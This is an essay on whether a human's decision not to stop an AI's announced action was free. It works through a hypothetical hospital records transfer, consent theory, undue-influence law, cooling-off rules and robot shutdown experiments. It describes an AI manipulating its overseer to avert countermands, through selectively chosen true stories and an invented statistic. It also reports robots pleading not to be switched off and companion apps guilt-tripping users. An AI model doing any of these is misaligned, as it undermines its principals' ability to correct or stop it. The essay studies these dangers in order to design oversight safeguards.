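# Retrospective endorsement after a cooling-off period as evidence that an oversight choice was free

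## What the test is and the problem it answers

Retrospective endorsement is a person's later judgment that an earlier decision was right and was their own. It offers people who oversee AI systems a check on decisions not to intervene. When an AI announces what it is about to do and a person with the authority to stop it lets it go ahead, the AI may have talked the person into it. The check is to take the AI out of the conversation, wait a while, and then ask whether the person still stands by the decision.

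Suppose an AI that runs part of a hospital's back office tells the operations manager that it will move the patient records to a new supplier in 48 hours unless she stops it. She asks what happens if the transfer breaks off halfway and why it chose this supplier. The AI answers all her questions at length, and she lets the move proceed. Thirty days later, somebody asks her whether she stands by her decision.

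The manager is the AI's principal, meaning the person or body that it acts for and that has the authority to stop it. A countermand is her order to stop or reverse something the AI is doing or plans to do. She gave a non-countermand instead, which requires that she know about the move, know she can stop it, and let it stand. If the notice had gone to her spam folder, the records would still have moved, but her silence would not have been a decision that anyone could examine.

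An approval at least leaves a signature, but when someone simply lets a decision stand, there is no record unless somebody makes one. A busy person can also let a decision stand because they are tired as easily as because they are convinced.

### Why the power to say stop may not be worth much

The case for relying on countermands draws on a distinction from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an "open-ended mandate" to act in the world in pursuit of broad and perhaps very long-range aims. The hospital's AI is a genie if someone ordered it to find a better place to store the records and it will stop once they have moved. It is a sovereign if it manages the hospital's data as it sees fit and moving the records is just its current task.

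The two types are less distinct than that suggests. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, Bostrom grants that a system of either type could describe what it will do before doing it, and that each could more or less imitate the other. A notice with a 48-hour window is such a description, so the notice alone doesn't show which type the hospital has.

The remaining way to identify a genie is to check whether the human's instructions still count once the AI has started work. The reading-group notes call this oversight, the degree to which humans have an ongoing say in what the AI does. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, which equates systems built to follow limited orders with Bostrom's genies, argues that such systems are safer partly because they can query their user before and during the task. The ability to countermand an AI is therefore an appealing test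 for a genie, because an AI that stops when its principal tells it to is still taking orders, even if it showed great initiative in planning the task.

Obedience only concerns what the AI does after a countermand arrives, but the AI may also influence whether one arrives. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 managers each read a plan like this one, and that 40 would stop it if they thought it over by themselves, but only 2 would after a long talk with the AI. The AI can obey both countermands and pass any inspection of its obedience, and 38 plans still go through that the principals would otherwise have stopped. If the talk reduced the 2 to 0, the AI would in practice have the final say at the hospital, after a 48-hour delay.

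Bostrom raised a version of this danger for oracles, systems that only answer questions. An oracle might choose its answers to "subtly manipulate us" into serving a hidden agenda. While the manager is asking questions, the hospital's AI is an oracle as well as a genie, and any failing as an oracle can disable the safeguard that made it acceptable as a genie.

Even an honest AI could leave the manager badly placed to judge the outcome, because it has to summarise. According to the reading-group notes, she will notice a subtle flaw only if the AI directs her attention to it, which requires the AI to know which features might bother her. If it is wrong about her values and doesn't know where, it will unintentionally leave out the detail that matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that developers build current agents to present their own processing on their own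 terms, and that human oversight is a meaningful safeguard only if the human can see what the agent is doing without relying on its account. The manager can't do that if everything she knows about the new supplier came from the AI.

### Persuasion and manipulation

The drop from 40 countermands to 2 could be innocent. Perhaps the managers had misread the plan and the AI explained it. A good assistant should be able to talk people out of mistaken countermands. But the drop is a reason to check whether the AI manipulated the managers rather than persuading them.

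Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, organise the possible definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An AI has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. If developers rewarded the hospital's AI for completed projects, a countermand would reduce its reward, so it would have an incentive to prevent one. A system can have an incentive without acting on it, so they consider intent separately. On their definition, a system has intent when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The definition is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents, and they say explicitly that it makes no claim about a machine's mind. An AI would show such a pattern if its answers shifted from manager to manager towards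 whatever eased each one's particular doubts.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues discuss a counterfactual definition of harm, under which an action harms someone if they would on balance have been better off without it.

Of the four, covertness does the most to distinguish persuasion from other kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues count influence as persuasion if the manager is aware of it and meaningfully assents to it, and as coercion if she is aware of it but doesn't assent. They think manipulation probably requires some concealment, though it doesn't require any false statements. In their example, a person who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real, recent crashes. An AI could do the same to the manager by telling her true stories about the old supplier's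 outages, chosen because outages frighten her.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) raises a decent objection to relying so heavily on covertness: a guilt trip still looks manipulative even when the target can see what is happening. To cover both covert and open influence, manipulation can be defined as influence that gets a person to decide by deceiving them or bypassing their judgment, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. A free choice, in the limited sense that matters here, is then one that was the principal's own and not the product of manipulation. Because this definition does not require harm, the choice might not have been free even if the transfer goes very well.

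One could in principle check for manipulation directly, but each axis of it is hard to measure. Testing for intent usually requires access to the system's internal model of the world, which nobody can simply read off from a language model. Covertness seems easier to test, because one can ask the person whether she knew what the AI was doing. But Carroll and colleagues warn that people misunderstand how these systems work, and that merely asking whether an AI changed someone's behaviour can nudge them towards answering yes. A direct check also needs a baseline, because any conversation changes a person a little, and she wanted some of that change.

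In discussing recommender systems, they also mention the option of asking users who have changed whether they approve of the change. They call this a good starting point but concede that it assumes a person's earlier and later judgments can be compared. The test for non-countermands is based on the same idea.

### The robot that asked to stay on

This matters because machines can get people to hold back from stopping them, and it takes surprisingly little to do so.

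Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, had 85 people, nearly all of them students, spend about ten minutes each with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The participants planned a week of activities with it and then played a question-and-answer game. With about half of them the robot joked and talked about itself, and with the rest it kept to the task. Then the experimenter told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked, an option nobody had mentioned until then. For 43 participants the robot responded by begging them not to, saying it was scared. For the other 42 it stayed silent. (A person in another room was operating it throughout.)

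Of the 43 participants who heard the robot's plea, 13 left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no plea. At the second group's rate, about 1 of the 43 would have left it on anyway, so the plea probably accounts for around 12 of the 13. Participants who switched the robot off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds when it pleaded and 4.7 seconds when it did not. Whether the robot had been chatty or businesslike beforehand made no significant difference to the decision.

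Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they didn't want to act against its will (some gave more than one reason). Three said they left it on because they had a free choice. At least two of those three had heard the robot's plea, since only one of the 14 hadn't. We can't tell from their accounts whether the plea influenced them, and comparing them with the group that heard no plea doesn't tell us for any one person either. The comparison can only show that something led about a dozen people who would otherwise have switched the robot off to leave it on.

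It is a little hard to say whether this was manipulation. The plea was completely open, which suggests persuasion if we judge by covertness. But the fear was fake, which is enough to make it manipulation under a definition that includes deception.

The strength of the effect varies across other versions of the experiment. In a 2007 forerunner by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, described in IEEE Spectrum, participants played a game with a robot for about eight minutes before a voice on an intercom told them to switch it off and said this would erase its memory and personality forever. The robot begged, and every participant still switched it off, but they took almost three times as long when it had seemed intelligent and agreeable. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, told participants at the outset to turn the robot off after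 the task. When the time came, the robot asked them not to and said it was afraid of the dark, and 35 of 106 (33%) left it on. Participants who had supervised the robot complied with its request about as often as those who had worked with it as an equal. The study had no group without the plea, so the 33% isn't a clean measure of the plea's effect, though it is close to the 30% that Horstmann and colleagues found.

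People can see a shutdown in social terms even without a plea. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students turn off an industrial robotic arm that had seemed to follow what they were doing. All of them described the shutdown in human terms, and when the motors simply cut out, most spoke as if the arm had died. The experiment measured how people interpreted the shutdown, not whether they refused to do it, so it helps explain the other results more than it adds to them.

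The nearest language-model counterpart concerns how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps and found that the app answered 37% of them with an emotional tactic, such as a guilt appeal or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Staying in a chat is similar to letting an AI's plan stand, though not the same, because someone has decided to stop and the AI gets them to continue.

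Curiosity and anger kept people on the app, and enjoyment had little to do with it. The same tactics also made people more likely to see the app as manipulative and to want to abandon it. This is mildly encouraging for a test based on later judgment, because asking people revealed a difference between what they did and what they thought of it. The encouragement is limited, though, because a clingy goodbye is easy to recognise as a trick.

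The laboratory rates don't predict how likely the hospital manager is to give in. The students had nothing at stake and were dealing with a novelty, while she is responsible for patient records and has far more reason to hold firm. But the students heard only two sentences of pleading, a crude form of persuasion compared with 48 hours of fluent, well-informed answers from the kind of system that can now out-persuade expert humans. The experiments do show that a machine can cause a person not to countermand it, and that the person may afterwards describe this as a free choice.

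### The test, step by step

For the hospital, the test runs as follows.

1. Record the decision. While the 48 hours are still running, someone saves the whole exchange between the manager and the AI, confirms that she knows she can stop the move, and has her write down why she is letting it stand.
2. Remove the influence. The AI stops communicating with her about the transfer. Someone else tells her how it influenced her and which of its statements were false, which is known as debriefing.
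3. Wait. The 30 days are a cooling-off period, a set time between the decision and its review during which the original influence is absent. The hospital fixes the length in advance, so that nobody can stretch it until the answer suits them.
4. Ask. Someone other than the AI asks whether letting the move stand was right and whether the decision was her own. If she says yes to both, that is retrospective endorsement. If she says she should have stopped it, or that the choice wasn't really hers, that is repudiation.
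5. Compare. A comparison group of managers faces the same decision without the AI's influence and later gets the same question. If they endorse their decisions as often as managers who talked to the AI, her yes may reflect little more than how people generally feel about things they have already done.
6. Interpret. The quantity of interest is the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable her answer is if the choice was free than if the AI manipulated her. A ratio near 1 makes the answer nearly worthless as evidence of freedom, however sincerely she gives it.

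This test measures what the person now thinks of the choice she made. Replaying the decision without the AI would instead estimate what she would have chosen on her own.

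## What a later endorsement would have to show

On day 30 the hospital manager says she stands by it. She could be endorsing the outcome, because the transfer went well and the records are safe. She could be endorsing her decision to let it go ahead as the right one given what she knew then, whatever has happened since. Or she could be endorsing the AI's influence on her, having looked back at how it talked to her during those 48 hours and found nothing to complain about. She could endorse one of these without the others. For example, she might still defend her decision after a fire at the new supplier destroyed the records, or be furious to learn that the AI had invented a statistic even though the transfer went perfectly.

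The outcome has little bearing on whether her choice was free, since nothing the supplier did afterwards can change why she kept quiet. It can, however, expose a lie if the AI promised something that never arrived. Her view of the decision helps show whether the choice was her own, and her view of the influence helps show whether the AI manipulated her. But someone asked "do you stand by it?" will probably think first of the outcome, because she has been living with it.

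### Whether there was a decision to endorse

A. John Simmons, a political philosopher, asked when silence counts as consent because so many theories of government depend on citizens having silently agreed to something. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, starts with a board meeting. The chairman announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections, and nobody speaks. Provided nobody was asleep, the members have consented as fully as if they had shouted "aye". Simmons sets five conditions for reading silence this way:

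1. The situation clearly calls for consent or refusal, and the person knows it.
2. There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely bad consequences for the person.

If the manager read the notice and it told her how to reply, the hospital meets the first three conditions. It would fail the fourth if a countermand needed three directors' signatures on a Sunday. Simmons's example is a board that accepts objections only in the form of a perfect back handspring. The hospital would fail the fifth if she would lose her job for stopping the AI. Ordinary awkwardness doesn't prevent consent, so board members who keep quiet because they are nervous of the chairman, or afraid of losing a lift to the station, have still consented. Likewise, a manager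 who kept quiet because she felt silly arguing with a machine made a choice, though it may not have been a free one.

Consent in Simmons's sense also gives the other party a right and obliges the person consenting not to interfere. Not countermanding the transfer needn't do either, since the manager can presumably still stop it halfway. The conditions are still useful because they rule out silences that come from confusion or from having no real way to object.

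Simmons allows that the conditions can lapse if the person confirms that the silence was meant as consent. A later conversation could therefore clear up an ambiguous silence, although a note written during the 48 hours would do it better. Confirming what a silence meant is different from approving of the result. Simmons separates the act of consent from an attitude of approval, and holds that the attitude has no bearing on whether the act took place. If the notice went to spam, the manager never made the decision, even if she is delighted with it on day 30.

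Meeting all five conditions doesn't make the choice free. Simmons writes in *Consent* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) that consent must be voluntary to bind, which rules out undue influence as well as coercion, and that deception can stop consent from binding because the person lacked crucial facts.

### Being glad about how it turned out

*"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) examines whether being glad of a choice later shows that it was right. In one example, Harman is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a movie. She realises that she'll be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should work. This seems sound, but the same reasoning would mislead a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. She can correctly predict that she would love the child and be glad she had it, yet she ought to wait.

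The young mother's later gladness is reasonable. She isn't confused or misled by false evidence. She is glad because she loves a particular child, who didn't exist when she was choosing. Harman concludes that a preference can be reasonable afterwards without having been reasonable beforehand. This refutes a tempting principle she calls Reflection for Desires, which says roughly that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you will be no worse placed to judge then, you should have that preference now. The same principle may well hold for beliefs, because beliefs aim at the truth and the truth about a given matter doesn't change. But what it is reasonable to want can change with whom we love and who we have become.

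Harman thinks later gladness is usually a good sign that a choice was right. In her example, she is glad she worked because working was the better option, which is also why it was the right choice. But this inference can fail. The gladness may be unreasonable, as with a drug that leads you to make terrible choices and be happy with them. It may also rest on misleading evidence, attachment to someone, or an inability to identify with the person you would otherwise have been.

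At the hospital, the obvious worry is that the manager's later gladness rests on misleading evidence. If she still believes a false story about the old supplier, she will be glad on day 30 for the same bad reason that kept her quiet on day 2. Attachment is easier to miss. In a month she may have come to like the new supplier's staff, which would make her gladness sensible but very weak evidence about the original decision. She might also have been just as content had she stopped the move. Harman notes that in several of her cases the person would be glad whichever choice they made, so their gladness isn't evidence of which choice was right.

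All this concerns whether the choice was right, but a choice can be right without being free. For example, an AI could trick the manager into making the decision she should have made.

### Standing by the decision

Approval of the decision itself looks more promising, because some philosophers treat endorsement as part of what makes a choice one's own. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", the classic source, distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires about which desires to have. A second-order volition is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A person exercises freedom of the will, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Pomona College course notes, in "securing the conformity of his will to his second-order volitions".

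Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug while wishing that the craving didn't move him, so his will isn't free. The willing addict is happy to have the craving. Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug freely and "has made his will his own" (quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, 2019). Yet his will isn't free either, because the craving would win even if he wanted it not to. As the philosopher T. M. Scanlon puts it, he acts on a desire he wants to act on only by coincidence.

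The manager could be in the position of Frankfurt's willing addict. Suppose she is content to have let the move stand, but the AI was so persuasive that she would have let it stand no matter how she felt about being persuaded. On Frankfurt's account, her endorsement can make the choice hers, but it doesn't show that she could have stuck to a different one.

Frankfurt is concerned with how a person regards her desires when she acts on them, but the manager gives her view a month later and may have changed her mind in either direction. So even someone who fully accepts Frankfurt's theory should treat her answer only as evidence about her earlier attitude.

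Gerald Dworkin addressed a different gap, the possibility that an outside influence might produce the endorsement as well as the desire. In his 1981 essay "The Concept of Autonomy", he counted people as autonomous only if they identified with their desires and nothing had shaped this identification in a way that made it alien to them. That seems right, but it limits what an interview can prove, because we can't learn from the manager's endorsement that her choice was free unless we already know that the endorsement was free. Dworkin later revised the theory to emphasize the capacity to reflect on one's desires and change them. This suggests asking what the manager could do during the 48 hours, as well as what she thinks of her choice now.

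### Standing by the influence

John Christman shifted the focus from the desire itself to how the person came to have it. In his *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if three conditions hold, which Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) sets out in full. First, she did not resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance is not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

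This condition fits the hospital case well because the manager probably didn't notice her opinion shifting as the AI answered her questions. On day 30, someone can show her the transcript and ask whether she would have resisted had she seen what was going on. She might reply that she would have pushed back on the outage stories had she known the AI picked them because outages frighten her. But the question is still a hypothetical about her earlier self, and she answers it already knowing how the transfer went. Christman's other conditions need evidence from outside the interview, such as whether the AI sent its longest answers at the end of a double shift.

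A manager can't judge an influence she doesn't know about. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) argues that people can tell whether a shift in their values fits who they are only if they can in principle notice it. The paper describes an experiment in which people wrote about social media with a slanted AI writing assistant. Only 10% detected the slant when it matched their own opinion, and 30% when it went against their opinion. Without a debriefing, a manager's approval of the AI's conduct is based on what she imagines it did.

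Even a full debriefing might not settle whether the choice was free. Robert Young proposed that we are autonomous if we still identify with our desires after learning how we got them, which is close to the test for the hospital. Christman objects that conditioning could be strong enough to keep people identifying with a desire even after they learn where it came from.

Christman also points out that someone could autonomously want her choices formed in a very odd way. A manager who knows that she vetoes everything new might instruct the AI to pressure her as hard as it can. If she chose this arrangement freely, the AI is following her own policy when it pressures her, even though someone who read only the transcript might call it manipulation.

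### People who endorse everything

As Wenzel explains in a review, Alfred Mele's 2019 book *Manipulated Agents* compares normal and manipulated agents who are roughly identical when they act but have very different pasts. Chuck, a normal agent, enjoyed torturing animals when he was young but had qualms about it, so he set out to get rid of the qualms and succeeded. He now kills people wholeheartedly. Sally, a manipulated agent, is one of the kindest people on Earth until manipulators replace her values overnight with ones like Chuck's. The next afternoon, she kills her neighbour George without reservation. If you asked Chuck and Sally that evening whether they stood by what they had done, both would say yes, but Mele holds only Chuck responsible.

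Philosophers on both sides of the free-will debate mostly share the intuition that manipulation of this sort makes a person unfree. Sripada writes in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* that they disagree about why. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes one answer, which is that Sally's new attitudes bypassed her capacities to control her own mind. This answer is very close to the definition of manipulation used for the hospital.

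*Quality of will and radical value reversals* does not go as far as Mele. In its example, a devoted father called Billy wakes up with implanted selfish values and considers going golfing while his children, aged 2, 4 and 5, look after themselves. The paper argues that such a reversal may make people less blameworthy, but that we should explain away the intuition that it removes all blame. This is a reasonable position on blame, but it does little to restore endorsement as proof of freedom, because one can blame Billy a bit and still deny that his new values were his own.

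Mele's cases show that endorsement is not sufficient for freedom, since one clear counterexample is enough. They don't show how often endorsement and manipulation occur together in real life. Sally's manipulators could rewrite her values overnight, whereas the hospital's AI had two days and could use only words. A cooling-off period also helps only if the change wears off. Sally would repudiate the killing the morning after her manipulators restored her old values, but if they left the new ones in place, she would keep endorsing it however long the period lasted.

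In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) considers whether responsible agents need a certain kind of history or only need to lack a bad one. The weaker requirement is enough for the hospital. Nobody has to trace the manager's choice back to her deepest convictions, as long as the AI didn't manipulate her into it.

### Free choices that people regret

Endorsement isn't necessary for freedom either. Suppose the AI told the manager the truth, she thought carefully and let the move stand, and then the new supplier went bankrupt in a scandal nobody could have foreseen. She may well say she should have stopped it, even though the choice was entirely her own.

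Some people don't approve of a choice even when they make it. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister argues that theories built on endorsement have trouble with certain kinds of agents, starting with anyone who has deliberately eaten a Twinkie. A person can knowingly choose to eat a snack cake and disapprove of themselves throughout.

Repudiation therefore covers two different answers. "I should have stopped it" criticises the decision, and people often say this about choices they made freely. "That wasn't really my choice" addresses the relevant question, which is whether the choice was free. It could still be wrong, because blaming the AI is a comfortable way to explain a bad month.

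### What English courts require

English judges have long dealt with a practical version of this problem. Under the doctrine of undue influence, a court can undo a gift or contract if one party's influence over the other prevented an independent decision. The disputes often involve parents or religious superiors. Judges look at how the giver reached the decision rather than whether the giver was pleased. In a 2002 judgment, available on BAILII, a free archive of case law, the Court of Appeal asked whether the giver had acted "only after full, free and informed thought".

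Being well informed doesn't by itself show that a person chose freely. In *Moursi v Doherty* (2019), the judge set out the principle that a person may fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone's undue influence. Outside advice helps only if it has an "emancipating effect", and whether it does is a question of fact.

A person can later confirm a transaction that began this way, and after that it stands. Under *Moxon v Payne* (1873), a leading authority, the confirmation counts only if the person knows all the facts, knows that those facts give them the right to undo the transaction, and is completely free of the original influence.

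*Kempson v Ashbee*, a year later, shows how strictly judges could apply the requirement of knowledge. The court refused to treat a bond signed in 1866 as confirming a closely connected one from 1859, because the signer hadn't known that the earlier bond was invalid. Similarly, if the hospital manager signs off on phase two of the transfer, she hasn't endorsed phase one. The authorities don't entirely agree on how much law a person must know. The treatise chapter *Undue Influence And Imposition* cites both cases but states that knowledge of the law isn't necessary. The stricter rule is easy for the hospital to meet, since someone can tell the manager that she may still reverse the move.

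Silence while the influence lasts does not count as endorsement. According to Law Journals' summary of *Evans & ors v Lloyd & anr* (2013), if undue influence had made the disputed gifts voidable, a failure to object during the relationship would not have prevented a challenge to them.

Silence after the influence ends is harder to interpret, as one famous case shows. In 1871 Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood whose members took vows of poverty and obedience. She soon made a will leaving everything to the superior, Miss Skinner, and gave her property away over the next few years, including railway stock. She left in 1879 and became a Catholic, but didn't sue for the return of her money until 1885. According to The Spectator, the trial showed that she was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer.

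The Court of Appeal decided *Allcard v Skinner* in July 1887, according to ICLR's official report. The court found that Allcard's gifts were open to challenge for undue influence, but she lost because she had waited too long. Lord Justice Lindley thought that she had considered her position on leaving and chosen to let the gifts stand, which in his view was equivalent to confirming them. Lord Justice Cotton dissented.

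The Spectator reports that Miss Allcard's first Catholic director had dissuaded her from asking for the money back. So the silence that Lindley took for a choice was partly due to another religious adviser. The hospital could easily make the same mistake if it removed the AI but left the manager with a chief information officer who had championed the new supplier.

Delay can also defeat a claim for reasons that have little to do with what the giver wanted, because courts protect people from stale claims. In *Wright v Vanderplank* (1855), a daughter had made her father a gift that a court would have set aside if it had been challenged promptly. Her husband sued after her death, nearly ten years after the deed, and lost because of the delay. Since a gift can stand without having been free, the hospital shouldn't treat 30 days without a complaint as an endorsement.

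### The checklist at the hospital

The courts' conditions and the philosophers' distinctions suggest five things to check before giving the manager's yes any weight.

1. She made a choice. She read the notice, knew the deadline, and could have stopped the move easily and without serious harm to herself.
2. The influence has ended. The AI no longer talks to her about the transfer, and nobody else with a stake in it has taken over the persuading.
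3. She knows the facts, including what the AI got wrong, what it left out and how it fitted its answers to her.
4. She knows that she can still undo the move, and what that would cost.
5. She says expressly what she thinks of the outcome, the decision and the influence, one at a time.

Suppose she allowed the transfer and the AI has not mentioned it since. At the debriefing she learns that the AI told her the old supplier had 11 outages last year, when it had 4. She says that the transfer has gone well, that she would have allowed it even if she had known there were only 4 outages, and that she resents the exaggeration. A single yes or no would have left out most of this. Her answer about the influence confirms that the AI deceived her. Her answer about the decision suggests that the deception made no difference. That may be true, but she is guessing what she would have decided if the AI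 had given her the correct number.

Suppose instead that the AI's figures were right, and that she passes every item and endorses the outcome, the decision and the influence. In effect, she has made a new decision on day 30 to leave the records where they are, much as validly confirming a gift binds the giver from then on. Her answer is also some evidence that the original choice was free, because people whom an AI has tricked should object more often, once they know, than people it hasn't. But her endorsement can't make the original choice free if it wasn't free when she made it. A gift made under undue influence needs confirming because of that influence, and confirming it doesn't change how it was made.

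## Whether the action waits for the test or goes ahead

The hospital can run the test before or after the transfer. It can hold the transfer for 30 days, ask the manager whether she stands by her decision, and move the records only if she does. Or it can move them when the 48 hours end and move them back if she rejects the decision. Testing first delays the transfer, but moving the records first risks a loss that nobody can undo and changes the answer she is likely to give.

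The US Congress faced the same choice in 1968 over loans secured on people's homes. Sovern (2014) recounts in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* that the House voted to make lenders disclose their terms three days before a deal. Negotiators from the two chambers replaced this with a right to cancel within three business days of the deal, and they gave no reason in their report.

### Cancelling after the deal

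The right to cancel afterwards became a standard consumer protection. A Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in 1974 gives US buyers three business days to cancel most door-to-door sales. In the EU, buyers have 14 days to withdraw from a contract made at a distance or away from the trader's premises. Guichet.lu's *Right to withdraw after entering into a distance contract or off-premises contract* explains that they need no reason and pay no penalty. *To Withdraw Or Not To Withdraw* (Luzak, 2014) describes this right as an exception to the general principle that people must keep their contracts. Poland allows 30 days after an uninvited home visit and, according to *Off-premises shopping*, up to 12 months more if the trader never mentioned the right.

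American lawmakers were worried about high-pressure selling and expected its influence on buyers to fade once the salesman had gone. The hospital's test is based on the same theory. Eidenmueller thinks EU law grants withdrawal rights far too freely, but still lists doorstep sales among the situations that may justify one, because an outside influence distorts what the buyer wants.

Few buyers use these rights. In 1981 researchers working for the Commission questioned more than 1,400 consumers and found nobody who had cancelled a purchase under the rule. Executives in a companion survey estimated that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days. In 2010 Sovern's assistants found 155 businesses, mostly home-improvement contractors, that gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Of these, 35% said customers never cancelled within three days, 29% put the rate below 1%, and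 3% reported a rate of 10% or more. About nine in ten of the firms they called wouldn't answer questions, and those firms may well have been pushier.

In an interview for Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern said the low rates may mean that businesses responded to the rules by offering better deals, or that the rules just aren't doing any good.

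Some unhappy buyers seem to keep quiet. The 1981 survey found 28 dissatisfied buyers, of whom 87% did nothing. Most of those said they weren't that dissatisfied, but 27% thought acting would do no good, and the same share didn't want to offend the salesperson. Whether sellers mention the right to cancel also matters. In the 2010 survey, 53% of the firms that gave only written notice said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those that also told buyers aloud. One seller explained, "We try not to bring it up because psychologically you may induce a cancellation." Sovern also suspects that buyers quickly get attached to what they've agreed to buy and discount signs that they chose badly.

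Consumers have to start a cancellation themselves, but the hospital will ask the manager directly. Harrison, in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work*, reports an experiment in which people offered a cooling-off period didn't change their minds even when they considered the alternative better. Around 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked if they still wanted to opt in. Hoeppner (2012), in *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection*, proposes that the law presume a buyer has withdrawn unless the buyer confirms the deal. The hospital should likewise not count silence on day 30 as an endorsement.

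A right to cancel can also make it easier to get someone to agree in the first place. Sovern cites a warning from a 1969 study that dealers could lower a buyer's resistance by mentioning the right. People also tend to overestimate how likely they are to use it. An AI that tells the manager she can always move the records back may lower her resistance in the same way, even if it is telling the truth.

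### Waiting before anything happens

Some US states make people wait a few days between buying a handgun and collecting it. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, in *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (2017), used changes in state laws since 1970 to estimate the wait's effect. They found that it cut gun homicides by about 17%, and they estimated that it cut gun suicides by 7% to 11%.

Nobody asks these buyers whether they stand by the purchase, and a buyer who collects the gun on the fifth day may no longer be angry. A wait can therefore prevent harm even if no buyer withdraws, so low withdrawal rates don't prove that waiting is useless. But this works only if the danger passes with time. The hospital's records would be just as exposed to a bad supplier in a month as they are today, so holding the transfer helps only if the manager changes her mind.

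Assisted dying gives a better idea of how many people withdraw from a serious decision. In 2019, Canadian law normally required a person to wait ten days after asking in writing for medical assistance in dying. Health Canada counted 7,336 written requests that year. People withdrew 263 of them (3.6%), and another 1,113 people (15%) died before they could receive assistance. Not all of those withdrawals and deaths fell within the ten days. Still, they illustrate how any compulsory wait protects a small group who change their minds but burdens a larger group who don't. In 2021 Parliament dropped the ten-day wait for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable.

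### Delay in bargaining experiments

Economists have tested the effect of a pause with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split 10 euros, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Responders often reject low offers, but a pause might lead them to accept.

*Let me sleep on it* (Grimm and Mengel, 2010) reports a large effect of delay among 168 students in Maastricht. Some responders answered as soon as they saw the offer, while others first spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire. Those who answered at once accepted none of the 1-euro offers and 16% of the 2-euro offers. Those who filled in the questionnaire first accepted 66% and 75%, respectively. Each condition had only 42 responders, but the gap is hard to dismiss.

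Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, got a much weaker result from 1,250 people online. Responders answered straight away, then learned they could revise it 24 hours later. When the stakes were cash, 40 of the 94 responders offered the smaller share of an 8:2 split rejected it at first, and 37 rejected it after the wait. When the stakes were tickets in a lottery with 500-euro prizes, rejections fell from 31 of 112 to 23.

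The main difference may be that Grimm and Mengel's responders hadn't committed themselves before the pause. Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that people may have stuck to their first answer to avoid contradicting themselves, in which case their study understates what cooling off can do. The experiments also differed in setting and length of wait, so comparing them doesn't settle whether the earlier commitment mattered. But the comparison gives the hospital a reason to put some of the delay before the manager's first decision, for instance by keeping the AI away from her for the last 12 of the 48 hours. By day 30 she will already have an answer on record, as Oechssler's responders did.

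In both experiments, where the pause had any effect, it mostly made people more willing to accept an offer they disliked. So if a manager's endorsement grows firmer over a month, she may have thought the matter through, or she may have stopped being annoyed with the AI.

### Approval rises once something is real

Another drawback of going ahead is that people seem to view things more favorably once they have happened. Laurin tested this in three field studies in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018).

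The first concerned San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 residents just before the ban took effect and 50 the following week. The later group viewed the ban more favourably.

In the second study, shortly before a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios took effect, she asked smokers in Ontario how much of their smoking they did in various places. Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that smokers who were asked again after the ban began lowered their estimates for the forbidden places, as if to make the loss seem smaller. Those asked again just before the ban began did not lower theirs.

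The third study surveyed the same Americans twice before Donald Trump's first inauguration and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes to his presidency improved once it had started, even among people who had wanted another candidate or thought he performed badly at the ceremony.

The water-bottle study is tiny, and different people answered before and after. The inauguration study is stronger evidence because Laurin registered the design and analysis in advance and tracked the same individuals. The size of the effect probably varies a lot by issue. Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing* notes that US support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while attitudes moved less after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage.

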